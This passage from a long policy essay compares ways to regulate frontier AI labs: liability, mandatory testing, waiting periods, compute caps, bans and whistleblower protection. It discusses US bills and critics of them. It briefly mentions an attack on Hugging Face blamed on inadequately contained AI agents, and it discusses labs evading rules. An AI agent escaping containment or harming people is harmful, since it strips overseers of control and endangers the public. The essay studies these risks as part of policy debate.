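| Liability | Somebody suffers harm and sues | The company at fault, or its insurer | Consequences | Dispute the cause, or go bankrupt |
| Mandatory testing | A lab is about to train, use or release a new model | The company, in fees and delay | Likely consequences | Keep the model in-house, if the rule covers only releases |
| Licensing | A company wants to go above a threshold | Every company above it, with smaller ones hit harder | Either | Stay just below the threshold |
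| Waiting period | A lab finishes a much stronger model | Mainly the leading lab | Research | Improve models in small steps, or use the new one secretly |
| Cap on computing power | A lab reaches the limit | Every lab at the limit | Research | Find better algorithms, or rent chips abroad |
| Ban | Any work on the prohibited kind of system | The whole industry in that country | Research | Move, or call the work something else |
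| Criminal penalties | A person breaks one of the other rules | That person | Either | Keep no records, or blame a subordinate |

Under liability law, labs can research what they like but must pay for the damage they cause. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei outlined the laws he wants for frontier labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the part on liability. It says companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed safety rules. Amodei thinks liability can't keep people safe on its own, and Mowshowitz agrees, because a company's incentives don't match the public's. For example, a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and nobody could sue it after an extinction.

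Liability is better suited to harms like the attack on Hugging Face, after which both the victim and the company responsible could still go to court. California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The case is less than three weeks old, but if California wins, other labs will have a reason to spend more on containing their agents, even if no legislature acts.

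Members of Congress disagree about whether such suits should become easier. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to help people harmed by AI sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Under Representative Sam Liccardo's plan, by contrast, a federal centre would define the industry's best safety practice for each kind of risk, and a lab whose model met that standard would not be liable under state law for that risk. The centre would raise the standard as practice improved. This gives labs a good reason to meet the standard, but people harmed in ways it didn't anticipate would lose a right to compensation.

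Mandatory testing is meant to catch dangers before anyone is hurt. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders to test the models too. The government could then block a model's training, internal use or release. Internal use matters because a lab can use a dangerous model in its own research without selling it. By contrast, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require testing before deployment, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

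If the government can block models after testing them, testing becomes a form of licensing, and someone has to decide which models are too dangerous. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving the government this power. Lifland expects constant argument over its decisions because the science of assessing these risks is so immature, but still prefers that to letting companies weigh the public's risk against their own profit.

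The American government has already blocked models without a statute of this kind. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give officials access to the most capable models before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei wanted mandatory tests instead, covering cybersecurity, biology, loss of control and automated research. Two days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice, although the order says it creates no such requirement. Amodei now asks for a defined procedure "to avoid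 arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His company's recent experience gives it an interest in such a procedure, but he is right to ask for one because a lab can't plan around rules that officials haven't published.

### Waiting periods, caps and bans

Amodei's most original proposal is a waiting period. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. He wants to stop labs from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which people play no part.

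Lifland's group estimates that the rule, if it began in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The group also assumes, generously, that the rule would cover every small improvement. If it didn't, a lab could release a string of slightly better models and argue that none was significantly more capable than the last.

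Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland estimates that keeping to this throughout would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks, but this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because its other research continued. Legislators who want delay should therefore consider a rule's effect on research as a whole, since a long pause in one part may hardly matter.

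Two months is a useful delay, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He prefers a cap on the computing power labs may use for AI research. Officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something closer to a test of safeguards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a plan in which labs would share limits on how far AI may surpass people and would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each one.

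Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), a critique from a free-market think tank, describes it as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing, with some of the most radical measures any American bill has contained. Even legislators who like the idea would have to define superintelligence in advance, because by the time everybody agrees that a system qualifies, it would be too late to ban building it. That probably means limiting computing power or particular kinds of research, and either limit would also catch some harmless work.

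Amodei opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI can be built safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. So the choice between a waiting period and a ban depends mostly on how long it will take to learn to control these systems. Someone could accept Amodei's plan if they expect this to take a few more months, but not if they expect it to take ten years.

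### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has got the government to write rules in its favour. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that tests and audits are fixed costs that a big lab with one family of models can absorb but makers of many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 40% at a start-up with sales of $50 million.

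A threshold can exempt small companies, but Sacks objects to the one he has seen. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint in October about a draft, which he says Anthropic wrote, that would regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected the threshold to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. That could happen with any fixed threshold, because training gets cheaper, but Congress could let an agency raise it each year. Exempting small developers also has a drawback because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

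Sacks's charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would require little change from it and a lot from some rivals. But any rule that makes everybody copy the most careful company gives that company an advantage, so the advantage alone doesn't show that the rule is bad. The waiting period would hurt the lab with the strongest model most, because it couldn't use that model, so a company trying to rig the rules while in the lead would be unlikely to ask for one.

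### Where legislation stands

None of Amodei's proposals is law. VandeHei and Allen wrote on 2 December that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since his first essay on pacing. The main federal response is still the voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September.

Congress has worked on many AI bills but finished none. Eleven left their committees over the summer, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were then drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, those hoping for a bipartisan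 bill weren't sure they could introduce one before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Republicans also blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senator Mark Warner, whose AI safety bill met a Republican objection, has promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

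The November elections may have improved the odds of new AI legislation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, finds an appetite for heavy regulation among members of the new Congress. But the administration wants light regulation, so a bill would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes this division as a chance for modest rules.

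Much of the argument is about preemption, which means using federal law to override state law, as the Senate draft would. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework, and Amodei wants any federal act to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. The Fortune commentary warns that this dispute could block everything else. Campaigners should compare any federal bill that includes preemption with the state laws it would remove, because a weak bill could leave the labs with fewer obligations than they have now.

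Some states have already acted. Lau and colleagues report that California passed two laws in September, one to certify independent AI evaluators and one to register auditors. Neither law stops a dangerous model, but mandatory testing needs testers whom both sides trust. Florida has gone further and tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

The companies' voluntary promises have also created a legal risk. Four paying chatbot users have proposed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever a court decides, company lawyers now have a reason to advise against another agreement. If a statute required the slowdown, the companies wouldn't need to agree on one among themselves.

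### Work that moves abroad or underground

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, made the best-known objection to strict law before most of these proposals existed. Asked whether a disaster caused by AI might make the world take the danger seriously, he replied that the places most likely to pass strict rules may also be the most safety-conscious, so the rules could slow careful researchers much more than reckless ones. He thought DeepMind, which led the field at the time, paid far too little attention to the risk but more than most of its rivals would, so any upheaval would probably put a less careful developer in front. He also expected panicking legislators to lock in bad rules, and a public backlash to turn AI researchers against safety work altogether.

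Bensinger offered some guesses, which he called very unreliable, about an AI disaster in 2023 if AGI were due in 2050. He gave an 85% chance that the disaster would make no major difference, 12% that it would make things a lot worse and 3% that it would make them a lot better. These guesses are about a frightened response to a catastrophe, so they are a poor guide to a bill that legislators have spent a year negotiating. He also allowed that slowing everything down might do some good overall, and guessed that delaying AGI from 2050 to 2060 would raise humanity's chances from 10% to 20%. A law that delayed AGI by years could therefore be worth having even by his pessimistic estimates.

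His point about careful companies looks weaker when one law covers the whole country. Suppose the law requires safety work that costs $100 million a year, and a careful lab already spends $80 million on it. The law costs that lab an extra $20 million, while a careless rival that has spent nothing must pay the full $100 million. The objection is stronger when laws differ between jurisdictions, because a lab could respond to a strict Californian law by moving its research to another state. That is a good argument for a federal minimum.

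Moving abroad helps a company avoid only some kinds of rule. If the United States requires tests before anyone sells a model to Americans, a lab gains nothing by training it in another country. But waiting periods and caps apply to the research itself, which a company could move abroad or foreign competitors could continue. Amodei thinks America's lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and wants to protect it by restricting exports to China. Lifland thinks the lead is far shorter than the many years that safety requires. Both can be right, because a six-month lead would cover a two-month delay, but a slowdown lasting years would need China's agreement.

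Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) concludes that the risk of driving research underground is too small to justify keeping loose publication standards. The fear is that if journals and conferences refused papers they thought too risky, the research might end up on a "black market", where it would escape criticism and become more dangerous. The institute gives good reasons to doubt this. Most AI researchers work for universities or companies, and their careers depend on publishing in respectable places. Dangerous work also gets little attention if it is rejected, without the prestige and readers that a famous journal would bring.

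It was about journals, and a criminal ban would give people a stronger reason to hide. The comparison also fails at frontier labs, where pay matters more than publication. A secret frontier lab is unlikely today because it would need a huge number of chips. Hiding forbidden work inside a known lab would be much easier. An inspector can see whether a company has released a model, but it would be much harder for her to find out whether its engineers had used that model to design the next one during the waiting period, though the engineers themselves would know.

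### Laws that make conscience cheaper

Suppose 20 people know that a lab has broken the waiting period. Six of them are concerned researchers, the same 30% as in the invented lab, and each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one of the six reports it is about 26%. If stigma has reduced the six to four, the chance falls to 19%. If all six remain and legal protection doubles each researcher's chance of reporting to 10%, it rises to 47%. So a campaign that drives concerned researchers away makes these laws harder to enforce, and protecting those who stay helps enforcement.

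Lab staff who speak out have little legal protection today, because most whistleblower laws cover people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, and many of the worst things a frontier lab might do aren't illegal yet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he already owned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage and that the law offered him little help.

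Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would protect people who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee could go to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, and if the company retaliated, she could get her job back and double the pay she had lost. The bill would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration.

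California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety warnings only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion of damage. An employee who foresaw something like the attack on Hugging Face might well not be protected.

Grassley's bill went to a Senate committee on the day he introduced it and was still there in June 2026, despite a letter of support from 22 organisations, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always treats as essential. In August Sayidali and colleagues considered this the protections' best chance of a vote. A House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also has a section against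 retaliation. As of early December, staff at frontier labs still had no federal whistleblower law written for them.

The bill would not cover everybody who needs it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it could leave out evaluators whom a lab hires on contract, and employees who report breaches of state AI law. The first gap would affect Martin if he moved to an outside evaluator, though the defence amendment covers contractors. Employees could also lack protection if they tell the wrong person. Coxon warned the public, and the three researchers whom OpenAI fired had been dealing with METR, but neither the public nor METR is on Legisletter's list of people to whom an employee can safely report. Some reports should be kept private because a description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, but Congress could still add accredited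 evaluators to the list.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company says the firing was unrelated to her objections, and outsiders can't tell. If the law made employers justify any dismissal that closely followed a safety warning, employees would have less to fear from speaking up. Managers might respond by hiring fewer people who seem likely to complain, which would recreate the selection effect in hiring.

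Agreements that tie shares to silence are easier to deal with. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators acted against the methods financial firms used to buy silence, and Congress could do the same here by voiding the silence clauses. If Irene took the pretraining job and left after a year, she would own $700,000 of shares, and the company could no longer threaten to take them away if she criticised it. But the law would do little to make leaving affordable, because she would still lose the other $2.1 million, which she hadn't yet earned.
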